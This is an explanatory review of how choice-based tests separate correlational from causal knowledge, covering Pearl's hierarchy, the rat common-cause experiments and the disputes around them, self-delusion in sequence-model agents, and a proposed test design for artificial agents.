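# Behavioural tests for interventional and counterfactual knowledge in learned AI agents

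## Observation, intervention and counterfactuals, and how choices can tell them apart

A behavioural test of causal knowledge uses an agent's choices to find out whether the agent tracks what its own actions cause, or only which events tend to occur together. The agent does not have to explain its choices. Psychologists have run such tests on children, rats, monkeys and apes, and computer scientists have adapted some of them and invented others for artificial agents.

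Learned agents choose actions in ways that come from training, not from hand-written rules. Training gives an agent a policy, which is a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Equally good policies can rest on quite different knowledge. For example, a barometer's needle falls before rain, so an agent that has only learned this correlation will carry an umbrella when the needle falls. An agent that understands that air pressure drives both the needle and the weather will do the same. Their daily behaviour is identical, but if both want a dry afternoon and can move the needle themselves, the agent that knows only the correlation may well force it up to prevent rain.

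### Three kinds of dependence

The standard terms for this difference come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three ways one thing, Y, can depend on another, X.

Observational dependence is how likely Y is when one sees X happen, written P(Y | X). Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shopper who buys toothpaste being more likely to buy floss. A shop can profit from that fact without knowing why it holds. Interventional dependence is how likely Y is when somebody makes X happen from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). An example is how likely my headache is to go if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual dependence is what Y would have been in the same case if X had been different, given what did happen. For example, if I took the aspirin and the headache went, I can ask whether it would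 have gone anyway.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call this ladder the Pearl causal hierarchy and match its levels to seeing, doing and imagining. They also prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. For example, we generally cannot determine the effect of an action from passive observation alone, however much data we have.

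The exact definitions of the levels start from a structural causal model, which is a list of mechanisms, one for each variable. Each mechanism computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some background factors that the model leaves unexplained. A causal graph represents the model with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention on X, written do(X), replaces the mechanism that normally produces X with a constant. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X and keeps every arrow out of X.

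Their smallest example uses two dice, with X the sum of the two numbers and Y the difference. If an observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is 0. Now suppose the observer ignores the dice and reports the sum as 2. This does not change the dice, so the chance that the difference is 0 remains one in six. Therefore P(Y = 0 | X = 2) is 1, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6. The sum and difference carry information about each other only because the same dice produce both. A common cause that makes two variables correlated, although neither affects the other, is called a confounder.

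### A worked example

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, explain confounding with exercise, heart health and age. The graph has arrows from age to exercise, from age to health, and from exercise to health. The following numbers are invented, and they make the last arrow idle: exercise has no effect on anybody's health. Half the people are young. Of the young, 80% exercise and 90% are healthy; of the old, 20% exercise and 30% are healthy. In a town of 100 people that gives:

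| | Exercise | Healthy among them | Do not exercise | Healthy among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young (50) | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Old (50) | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All (100) | 50 | 39 | 50 | 21 |

Of the 50 people who exercise, 39 are healthy, so P(healthy | exercise) = 0.78. Of the 50 who do not, 21 are healthy, so P(healthy | no exercise) = 0.42. The whole gap arises because the exercisers are mostly young, not because exercise improves health.

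An intervention cuts the arrow from age to exercise. If a mayor makes all 100 people exercise, the town still contains 50 young and 50 old people, of whom 45 and 15 are healthy, and P(healthy | do(exercise)) = 0.60. If the mayor bans exercise the answer is again 0.60. The two calculations differ in a single term:

P(healthy | exercise) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age | exercise)

P(healthy | do(exercise)) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age)

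where the sum runs over young and old. Seeing somebody exercise is evidence about their age. Making them exercise is not. The lower formula also shows that somebody who has only watched the town can still work out the effect of an intervention, provided they know the graph and have recorded everyone's age. With the ages missing, and for many graphs, the only way is to intervene and look.

Suppose a newcomer to the town chooses whether to exercise, where health is worth 1 point and exercising subtracts 0.1. A chooser guided by the correlation compares 0.78 − 0.1 = 0.68 with 0.42, and exercises. A chooser guided by consequences compares 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50 with 0.60, and stays at home. One observed choice is therefore enough to tell them apart, without any verbal report.

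The test can separate the two choosers only if the penalty for exercising is above zero and below 0.36. With no penalty, the consequence-guided chooser is indifferent and might exercise anyway; above 0.36, neither chooser exercises. The chooser must also not know which age group it belongs to. Among the young, 90% are healthy whether or not they exercise, and among the old, 30% are, so a correlation-guided chooser that knew its age would also find no benefit in exercise and would pass the test while still relying on correlation.

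Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, instructs a rational agent to weigh each outcome by its probability if the agent were to perform the action, which favours staying at home. Evidential decision theory, which Pearl dismisses in a footnote, weighs outcomes by their probability given the news that the agent has acted. The reason to stay at home, as the psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) explain in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, is that an event somebody brings about by intervening is not evidence of its usual causes. The newcomer does not become younger by going for a run. People seem to choose accordingly. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, by Hagmayer and Sloman, reports experiments in which participants chose by the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes, though it also discusses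 faulty causal inferences such as self-deception.

In the invented town, the correlation suggests a benefit that does not exist. A correlation can also point the wrong way. Bareinboim and colleagues' 2021 chapter describes an invented population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everybody were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug helps only patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Only those patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors prescribe the drug when they see it. An agent that treated everybody because of the recorded survival rates would cause more deaths than one that treated nobody.

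### What would have happened

A counterfactual question is more specific than a question about the effect of an action. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald did not kill Kennedy, somebody else did, but few accept that if Oswald had not killed Kennedy, somebody else would have. To judge the first, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and revise our belief about the killer. To judge the second, we go back in history, change what Oswald does, and let events run again without assuming that Kennedy dies.

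Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what actually happened. Action replaces the mechanism for X with the new value. Prediction runs the altered model with the inferred circumstances held fixed.

Dasgupta and colleagues work through the steps for exercise and health with a simple equation, in which a person's health is a weighted sum of age and exercise plus a term for everything particular to that person. In a version with invented numbers, where exercise does help, the equation is: health = 90 − 0.5 × age + 2 × hours of exercise a week + personal factor, where the personal factor averages zero. Suppose a woman of 60 exercises for one hour a week and scores 55, and we want to know what she would have scored with five hours. The first step, abduction, is to infer her personal factor, which must be −7 because the equation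 gives 62 without it. The second step, action, is to set her hours to five. The third step, prediction, is to calculate her new score, 90 − 30 + 10 − 7 = 63. Somebody who knew only her age, and was asked what five hours a week does for people of 60, would have said 70, which is 7 points higher because it leaves out the personal factor inferred from her actual score.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the same procedure covers the whole hierarchy. Omitting the action step leaves ordinary inference from observation, and omitting abduction leaves an intervention on a population about which one has learned nothing new. In the invented town, the probability that a resident is healthy without exercise differs at each level. It is 0.42 for a resident observed not exercising and 0.60 for a resident whom the mayor forbids to exercise. For a healthy resident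 who did exercise, the probability that she would still have been healthy had she not is 1, because exercise has no effect on anyone's health.

That last answer depends on the words "for anybody". If exercise made some residents healthy and equally many ill, the mayor's two experiments could still both give 0.60, even though some healthy exercisers would be healthy because they exercised. Experiments alone therefore do not generally settle counterfactuals. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues compute that only about 2% of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived had they taken it. No trial could measure that figure directly, because patients who died untreated cannot then be given the drug.

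### Agents that learn from reward

Most of the artificial agents in these tests learn by reinforcement learning. The agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. It repeats this over many episodes, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent that learns online tries its own actions and sees what follows, while one that learns off-policy works from records of how somebody else behaved.

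Observation and intervention correspond to seeing and doing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats a policy as an intervention, because it replaces whatever used to determine the action with the agent's rule. In one of its examples, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest, and young patients recover more easily whichever treatment they get. With one choice of the example's free parameter, nobody on treatment 0 in the doctors' records recovered, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. An agent that studied only these records, without the patients' ages, would prescribe treatment 1. An agent that assigned treatments itself would find recovery rates of 40% for treatment 0 and 30% for treatment 1, and would learn that treatment 0 is better.

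The online agent learns to prescribe the better treatment from the effects of its own actions, but it may do this just by keeping a running average of the reward for each of two buttons. Such an agent has learned an interventional quantity for the actions it has tried, with no causal graph to use when the buttons, the patients or the question change. High reward on the training task is therefore weak evidence of any richer causal knowledge.

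One response is to train the agent on many small problems with different causal graphs, so that memorised answers don't help. Dasgupta and colleagues use this method, which is called meta-reinforcement learning. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. It learns in two loops. In the outer loop, ordinary reinforcement learning slowly changes the network's weights over many problems. In the inner loop, the agent works out the current problem within a single episode, and it can still do this after the experimenters freeze the weights. They can then give it a held-out test, on causal graphs that they kept out of training. The agent must have worked out whatever it gets right about a new graph during that episode.

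### What makes a test discriminate

All the tests use the same logic as the newcomer's choice about exercise. Each test puts the agent in a situation where two kinds of knowledge lead to different choices, then scores the agent's choice. Most situations are useless for this because both kinds of knowledge lead to the same choice.

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reviews animal research, where it has been hard to tell causal understanding from learned association. The associative account, a long-standing rival to causal explanations of animal behaviour, explains choices by learned strengths of connection between events, without any representation of cause and effect. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a transparent tube with a trap below it, and pushing from the wrong end drops the food into the trap. A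 few capuchin monkeys solved the task after long trial and error. They could have understood how the trap worked or only learned which movements got them the food, and the errors they kept making suggested the latter.

Changing the apparatus helps rule out some explanations. Given different configurations of the tube, some chimpanzees picked the correct end almost at once. A rule of thumb based on the food's distance from each opening would not have produced those choices, so the result counts against that rule, though not against every rule of thumb. Torresan and Baltieri note that other researchers dispute the causal reading. Typically, passing a test rules out only the rival explanations that predicted a different choice, so the strength of the evidence depends on how good those explanations were.

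With artificial agents, the experimenter can run a stronger test by building a purely correlational rival for comparison. Dasgupta and colleagues compare their agents with a chooser that receives the exact correlations among the observable variables in each problem, with no sampling error, and picks whatever those correlations favour. No purely correlational strategy can beat it on average. In each problem, the agent must predict what follows when an outside force sets one variable, and they sort the problems by whether that variable has causes in the graph. If it has none, observing its value and setting it lead to the same prediction, so a correct choice doesn't show whether the agent used causal knowledge or only correlations. Only problems in which the variable has causes can separate the two accounts, so an average over all problems understates any real difference.

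### Why score choices and not answers

A researcher can ask an adult human about cause and effect, but not a rat or a network whose only outputs are moves in a game. Language models can answer fluently, but a correct answer may come from their training text. If a model answers that smoking causes cancer, it may have inferred this from the data in the question, or the claim may have appeared many times in that text.

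Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, measured how much this matters. They took yes-or-no causal questions from an existing benchmark and replaced the variable names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" X2. The causal graph, the probabilities and the correct answer stayed the same, so a model that reasoned from them should have scored the same. Across five small models, accuracy on interventional questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. Nine larger models, up to 671 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on average. The small models' accuracy fell most on topics with well-known causal claims, by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but rose on stories about water.

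Yu and Zhou also report no drop on purely observational questions, and conclude that placeholders don't simply make everything harder to read. The models' initial score of 50.8% on those questions weakens that argument, because it left little room for a drop. The pattern across topics is harder to dismiss. The models mostly had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the result doesn't show how current systems that reason at length would perform.

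*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models showed no preference for original passages, which they might have memorised, over paraphrases of them. The models probably retain something like a general pattern of which things people usually describe as causing which, rather than exact sentences, but even this is enough to make a verbal test unreliable.

Choices can have this problem too, because a language model agent also writes its choices as text, and descriptions of the classic experiments with children are common online. But an experimenter who scores choices can build a small world from scratch, give it a hidden rule that no document describes, and base the reward on the effects of the agent's actions there.

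## Does the agent treat its own action differently from the same event observed?

The common-cause test compares how a subject responds to an event it has only observed with how it responds to the same event when it has produced it. In the test's causal graph, a light causes both a tone and food. A subject that hears the tone, and cannot tell whether the light came on, should infer that it probably did and look for food. A subject that produces the tone by pressing a lever has learned nothing about the light, so it has no new reason to look. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to pressing one's own doorbell, after which the chime is no longer good evidence of a caller.

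Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the light comes on in 20 of 100 trials and always brings both the tone and food, and neither ever occurs without it. All 20 trials with a tone then have food, so P(food | tone) = 1. Now suppose somebody uses a lever to sound the tone in all 100 trials. The light still comes on in only 20 of them, and only those 20 have food, so P(food | do(tone)) = 0.2. As with exercise in the invented town, the two calculations differ in a single term:

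P(food | tone) = Σ P(food | light) × P(light | tone) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(food | do(tone)) = Σ P(food | light) × P(light) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2

where the sum runs over the light being on and off.

On a simple associative account, a subject that has watched these trials associates the tone with food equally strongly whoever makes the tone. It should therefore look for food equally often whether it made the tone by pressing the lever or only heard it. Looking less often after pressing would not by itself show causal knowledge, because pressing a lever might put a subject off food for some other reason. The test also needs a second sound that directly causes food to arrive. A subject with causal knowledge should look for food after this sound whether it made the sound or only heard it.

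### The test with rats

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, ran this test and concluded that the associative theories of the time could not explain the result. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) gives the details. The experimenters trained thirty-two hungry rats for six days in small chambers with a food trough. Each rat had twelve trials a day, four each of a light followed by a tone, the light followed by sugar water, and a noise together with sugar water. Each event lasted ten seconds. The experimenters swapped the tone and the noise for some rats, and replaced the light with a clicking sound for others, so that the result would not depend on a particular stimulus.

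Unlike in the invented example, the tone and the sugar water never came in the same trial. Blaisdell and Waldmann explain in *Rational Rats* that if the rats had met the two together, they might have taken the tone for a cause of food. The researchers relied on the rats to connect the tone and food through the light, and the rats did check the trough when they heard the tone.

After training, the experimenters put a lever into each chamber for the first time. In one chamber of each pair, pressing the lever produced ten seconds of tone. The rat in the other chamber heard the tone at the same moments, but its own lever did nothing. This method, called yoking, ensures that both rats hear the tone equally often. Other pairs had the same test with the noise. The next day the rats switched both roles and sounds, so a rat that had made the tone now only heard the noise. The experimenters measured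 how often each rat put its nose into the trough while the sound was on.

The analysis included 23 rats, after excluding five that had not learned to respond to the light and four whose data were lost to equipment failures. Rats that made the tone checked the trough less than rats that only heard it (F(1, 21) = 5.12, p < 0.05). For the noise there was no detectable difference (F < 1). The argument for causal reasoning depends on whether the effect of making the sound, rather than only hearing it, differed between the tone and the noise. The test of that interaction gave p = 0.05, which is at the conventional threshold.

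One possible objection is that the tone was linked to food only indirectly, while the noise was linked directly, and a weak habit may be easier to disrupt than a strong one. In a second experiment, with 40 rats, Blaisdell and colleagues compared the common-cause training with a chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. The tone's link to food was now indirect in both kinds of training. In a chain, making the tone should bring on the light and then the food, so rats should check for food as much after making the tone as after hearing it.

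This prediction failed while the tone was on. Rats that pressed checked less, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of training. The predicted interaction appeared only between ten and twenty seconds after the tone ended (p < 0.05). Food would have been due then for the rats with chain training, after ten seconds of tone and ten of light. For the common-cause rats, it would have been due during the tone, so it is less clear why their expectations should show up so late. *Rational Rats* describes the result as a difference during the tone, which doesn't match the supplement.

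Bowers and Timberlake raise the further problem that the rats could see the light was off during the first experiment's tests. In the invented example, a subject that knows the light is off should expect no food, whether it made the tone or only heard it. So the causal graph predicts a difference between making and hearing the tone only if rats treat a light they can see is off as one whose state they don't know. In the second experiment, the bulb was absent during the tests because a pilot study had found that rats with chain training didn't respond reliably to the tone with the bulb in place.

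### The follow-up by Leising and colleagues

Leising, Wong, Waldmann and Blaisdell (2008) tested whether any new event just before the tone would have the same effect as the rat's own action. In Blaisdell and Waldmann's summary of the experiments, one group of rats pressed a lever to make the tone, a second group only heard it, and a third heard an unfamiliar click just before each tone. The click lasted ten seconds in one experiment, and in another it lasted as long as the corresponding lever press by a rat in the first group. Only pressing the lever reduced trough checks. Blaisdell and Waldmann conclude that rats treat their own actions as special, perhaps because an action is usually independent of other events.

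Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions*, find this unconvincing. The comparison assumes that a rat would take an unfamiliar click for a cause of the tone without training, and a rat may also notice a click less than its own press.

In a third experiment, Leising and colleagues tested each rat on two days. The rat made the sound itself on one day and only heard it on the other. Rats checked the trough more on the day they only heard the tone, whichever day came first. As before, making the sound had no effect on checks if that sound had accompanied food in training. When the researchers pooled their experiments, the difference was already present at the first tone each rat heard in the test.

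The first-trial result cannot be explained by rats learning during the test that tones from the lever bring no food, because they could not have learned this before the first such tone ended. The result does not rule out explanations based on what the rat is physically doing, since a rat is just as busy with the lever on its first press as on its tenth.

### Too busy to check the trough

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, propose that a rat pressing a lever checks the trough less because it can't easily do both. They repeated the two main experiments and also recorded how much the rats pressed during the sounds. Rats checked the trough less in conditions where they pressed more.

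Blaisdell and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their rats pressed about equally often whether the lever produced the tone (21 presses on average) or did nothing (19). But these totals don't answer the objection, because they cover a whole session and only a rat whose lever works is certain to be at the lever when the tone starts. The noise result is better evidence against it, because rats that pressed to make the noise still checked the trough as much as rats that only heard it. If pressing physically got in the way of checking the trough, it should have done so for both sounds.

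This part did not replicate. Blaisdell and Waldmann point out that in the 2009 experiment, pressing significantly reduced checks with the sound that had accompanied food, but made only a small, non-significant difference with the tone. This is the reverse of the original pattern. In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) concede that they could not reproduce the crucial interaction, and that they know of no experiment that tests whether competition could explain it.

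Blaisdell and Waldmann also argue that if pressing crowds out checking, rats that press more should check less. They found no such correlation in their own data or in the 2009 replication. Dwyer and Burgess reply that some rats are simply more active and do more of both, which could hide the competition within a group. They compare conditions instead, and find less checking in conditions with more pressing. That seems a fair reply, but it also means that the correlations within groups cannot show whether pressing crowds out checking.

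*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) reports more damaging evidence. In the first experiment, pressing a new lever reduced trough checks just as much after chain training as after common-cause training. In the second, the rats learned before the test that the lever could produce the tone. This should have made it easier to attribute the tone to the lever, but pressing no longer affected checks. In the third, common-cause rats heard the tone after another cue that had preceded it in training. They checked the trough more than when an unrelated cue came first, although a rat that attributed the tone to the cue should have checked less.

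None of this proves that rats cannot reason causally. Dwyer and Burgess give the example of a person who turns on a sprinkler at the front of the house, which wets the windows. The person can't bring in the washing from the back at the same time, but may also understand that it isn't raining. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler explanation on principle. They also mention simulations by Kutlu and Schmajuk in which a purely associative model reproduces the original results, though they are unsure whether to call the model simple because it combines so many mechanisms.

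### What the rat does before it presses

In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake reject both explanations and start instead from how rats feed. A hungry rat first moves around, then noses into places where food might be, and finally grabs and bites things the size of prey. A lever is about that size, so a rat that grabs it is in the final stage of a feeding sequence and has probably just been at the trough. The yoked rat hears the tone at an arbitrary point in its own sequence. The two rats behave differently because they hear the tone at different stages.

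The original experimenters counted trough checks in ten-second blocks, starting when the tone began. Bowers and Timberlake repeated the common-cause training with 20 rats and recorded their position every tenth of a second, including before each press. During the tone, rats whose presses had produced it spent less time in the trough than yoked rats, as in 2006. They scored 13.1 lower on a count of tenths of a second in the trough. But in the ten seconds before the press, they had scored 12.4 higher than the yoked rats.

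A reduced expectation of food after the tone cannot explain a peak before it. Nor can it explain why rats that had made the tone then checked the trough less than they did at times when no tone was playing, since losing the expectation should only bring checking back to that normal level. Competition does little better. Explaining the pattern as a delay would mean that touching a lever beside the trough kept the rat away for 14 seconds, yet in these chambers a rat can work the lever with one paw on the trough. Bowers and Timberlake fitted curves for each explanation to the data. The feeding-sequence curve left a squared error of 2.4, against 41.3 for reduced expectation and between 37 and 50 for versions of competition. It had five adjustable parameters, more than any of the others, but still came out ahead after a penalty for complexity.

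Their strongest evidence comes from the yoked rats, which also touched their levers, although this had no effect. Around those touches, they checked the trough in the same pattern: a peak, a dip, and a second peak. So the dip occurs even without a tone that the rat could attribute to itself.

However, the experiment had no group with chain training or a direct cause, so it explains the basic drop in checking but not why the Blaisdell laboratory found no drop for the noise. The table compares the explanations with the results. The feeding-sequence account's entry for the noise is an inference from that account's emphasis on the press.

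| | Tone: made vs only heard | Sound paired with food: made vs only heard | Before the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal knowledge | Fewer checks | No difference | No prediction |
| Simple association | No difference | No difference | No prediction |
| Competition | Fewer checks | Fewer checks | No prediction |
| Feeding sequence | Fewer checks | Probably fewer checks | More checks |
| Result of Blaisdell and colleagues | Fewer checks | No difference | Not recorded |
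| Result of Dwyer and colleagues | No significant difference | Fewer checks | Not analysed |
| Result of Bowers and Timberlake | Fewer checks | Not tested | More checks |

The rat experiments are good evidence that rats check the trough less when they press a new lever, but weak evidence that causal knowledge is the reason, because that conclusion depends on the middle column, where results differ between laboratories.

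### Sequence models that learn from their own actions

An artificial agent can fail the test by treating a tone it has made as a sign of food. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how this happens in sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert can act by predicting what the expert would do next and then doing it.

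In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records contain the expert's choice and what was in the box, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

A model that learns from these records correctly gives each box a probability of one half of being the expert's choice. When it then observes the expert open box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and this is correct too, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Now the model has to choose for itself. It can do no better than pick a box at random, say box 1. Its own choice then goes into the series as if the expert had made it, and the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The true chance is one half:

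P(prize | box 1) = Σ P(prize | location, box 1) × P(location | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ P(prize | location, box 1) × P(location) = 1/2

Like the light in the rat experiments, the hidden location of the prize is a confounder. In the records, it determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside. When the model chooses without knowing the location, the location no longer affects the choice, but the model still makes predictions as if it did. Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion.

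This mistake does no harm when the model chooses only once, because it has already picked its box, but it can greatly reduce the model's reward over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five levers, or arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best.

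Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. This should make arm 3 look worse. To update its belief, the model multiplies the initial probability that an arm is best (0.2) by the probability of what followed if that arm were best. If it treats its own pull as evidence, it includes the probability that the expert would pull arm 3:

- Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- Any one of the other arms is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

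The probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises after a loss, to 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015), or 33%. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, it leaves out the middle factor and gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or about 8%. With the middle factor included, each further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds in its favour against every other arm, so after five losses in a row the model would assign an 89% probability to arm 3 being best.

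Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, in which arm 1 is the best. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run, won five times, and never tried arm 1. It settled mostly on arm 2 in another run and happened to settle on arm 1 in the third. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it explored several arms and ended on arm 1 in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains these results.

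### The proposed remedy

The problem arises for agents that learn by imitation, and the remedy is to let the agent learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ordinary reinforcement learning already does this, as Ortega and colleagues note, because it treats an action as a setting that determines which outcomes are likely, never as a random event that carries information.

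Counterfactual teaching is a proposed training method for sequence models. The agent chooses its own action and sees what follows. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals which action they would have taken at that point, and training adjusts the agent towards the expert's answer. Because the agent chose without access to the hidden facts, its actions in this training carry no information about those facts, and it learns not to treat its actions as evidence.

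This requires an expert who can answer during training. Recorded demonstrations are generally not enough. If the agent opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't solve this, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that recording. More recordings don't help, because the expert's knowledge influenced all of them. The error does little harm, though, when the agent's observations reveal the hidden facts.

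Language models can have the same problem because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the human writing the model learned from, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once its guess is in the text, the model may treat it as a fact.

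### Measuring the error in trained models

Douglas and colleagues tested for the error with a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned from games played by experts who knew the whole code. The network could learn the first ten digits but had to guess the rest. But in the experts' games, whenever one of the last five switches was flipped, its new position was correct. So after its own guesses, the network predicted that the lock would open.

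The agent's predictions about the lock opening had an error of 1.39, where zero would match the truth. After further training on games the agent had played itself, with its failures marked as failures, the error fell to 0.18. This makes sense because in the agent's own games, the choice of switch carries no information about the code.

The network's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so recording only how often it opened the lock would have missed the improvement in its predictions. In the padlock game, those predictions show that the error exists and that training on the network's own actions can reduce it. A behavioural test would need a further choice that depends on the predictions, such as whether to pay for another attempt or walk away.

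Douglas and colleagues point out that turning a language model into an assistant already involves training it on its own outputs. If the explanation is right, this training should weaken the error in current systems, at least in situations like those it covered.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a closely related problem, in which a driving agent learns from recordings that show the brake indicator on the dashboard. The human driver brakes because of a hazard, the indicator comes on, and the driver keeps braking, so the agent may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. A tester could check for this quite easily by switching on the indicator on an empty road and seeing whether the agent brakes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the general difficulty in the same terms as Ortega and colleagues. The demonstrations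 supply observational probabilities, while the imitator's own actions produce interventional ones.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) concerns world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action so that an agent can plan. In its artificial benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action enters the scene. Measuring how accurately a model predicts recorded data therefore cannot replace the common-cause test.

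*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the inference that the rats would have needed. When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one occurred should make the other less likely, just as pressing the lever accounts for the tone and makes the light less likely. GPT-4o and Claude showed this pattern in their ratings, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. But the models rated events in written scenarios, and a model could do this correctly and still treat its own earlier words as evidence.

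### Building the test for an artificial agent

A version for artificial agents can avoid most of the problems that divide the rat researchers. It should begin with better training data. If the light always brings both tone and food, an agent that has only watched cannot tell whether the tone causes the food, so it would be sensible for it to look for food after making the tone. Suppose instead that the light comes on in 20% of trials, and that the tone and the food each follow it 80% of the time, independently of each other. The agent can then see that, when the light is on, food is no more likely with the tone than without it. In this design, P(food | tone) is 0.8, while P(food | do(tone)) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

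During the test, the experimenter should hide the light so that the agent cannot see that it is off, and should deduct points each time the agent checks for food. If food is worth 1 point and the deduction is 0.5, checking gains 0.3 points on average after a tone the agent has only heard and loses 0.34 after one it has made. Any deduction between 0.16 and 0.8 makes checking worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

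Equal exposure is easier to arrange with networks than with rats. The experimenter can make two copies of the same trained network, let one press the lever, and play the same tones to the other at the same moments. The copies start out identical, unlike yoked rats, which have different habits.

Pressing and checking should happen at separate steps so that they don't physically conflict, and both copies should face the same choice after the tone of whether to check. The experimenter should also decide when the lever is available and make pressing it the only option at that step. Otherwise the agent may press at particular moments, as Bowers and Timberlake's rats did, and differ from its copy before the tone starts.

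The agent needs a record of its own actions among its inputs, or it cannot tell a tone it made from one it only heard. It also needs to know that the lever produces the tone. A single press followed by a tone could be a coincidence, so the agent should first practise with the lever while the food is locked away. This requirement is fair but demanding, since the effect disappeared when Burgess and colleagues gave their rats practice with the lever.

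As with the rats, the test needs a second sound that directly causes food. An agent might have learned never to check for food after a press, and would then pass the test with the tone for the wrong reason. With the second sound, that habit would make it miss food.

The experimenter should freeze the network's weights and count only the first tone the agent makes in each episode. Even with frozen weights, a recurrent agent can learn within an episode, so after a few unrewarded checks it could stop checking for food because no food had followed its own tones. Repeating the test with new stimuli and other causal graphs makes it harder for an agent to pass through a fixed habit.

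## Choosing well in causal structures never met in training

The common-cause test uses one small causal graph, which the subject has plenty of time to learn. Dasgupta and colleagues gave their agents a new graph in every episode, four steps to learn about it, and then a single choice that determined the reward.

### The task

Each graph has five variables, and each arrow between them has a weight of 1 or −1. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its direct causes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If A is the only cause of B and the arrow has weight −1, raising A by 5 lowers B by 5. The agent never sees one of the variables. This hidden variable has no causes of its own, but it may affect several of the others and so act as a confounder.

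In the first four steps, the agent gathers information and receives no reward. In the version with interventions, it picks one of the four visible variables at each step, the environment sets that variable to +5, and the agent sees the values of the others. Because +5 is far outside the normal range, any effects are easy to see above the noise. In the fifth step, the quiz, the environment picks a visible variable at random, tells the agent which one, and sets it to −5. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward.

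Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four options, the forced variable, is worth −5 and the other three average zero. An agent can raise this to about zero just by avoiding the forced variable. One simple learner with no memory of earlier steps did this and averaged 0.08. An agent has to learn something about the current graph to earn much more.

The switch from +5 to −5 prevents an agent from repeating what worked before. If the quiz also used +5, the agent could recall which variable was highest when it made the same intervention earlier, and pick that one. With −5 the effects are reversed, so a variable that had risen to 5 now falls to −5.

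Each of the ten possible arrows has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no arrow, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. The experimenters picked 12 graphs at random and kept them out of training, along with every graph that differed from one of the 12 only in how the variables were labelled, so that no agent would meet a test graph in training under other labels. These 408 graphs formed the test set. After training, the experimenters froze the weights and tested eight copies of each agent on every test graph four times, forcing a different visible variable each time.

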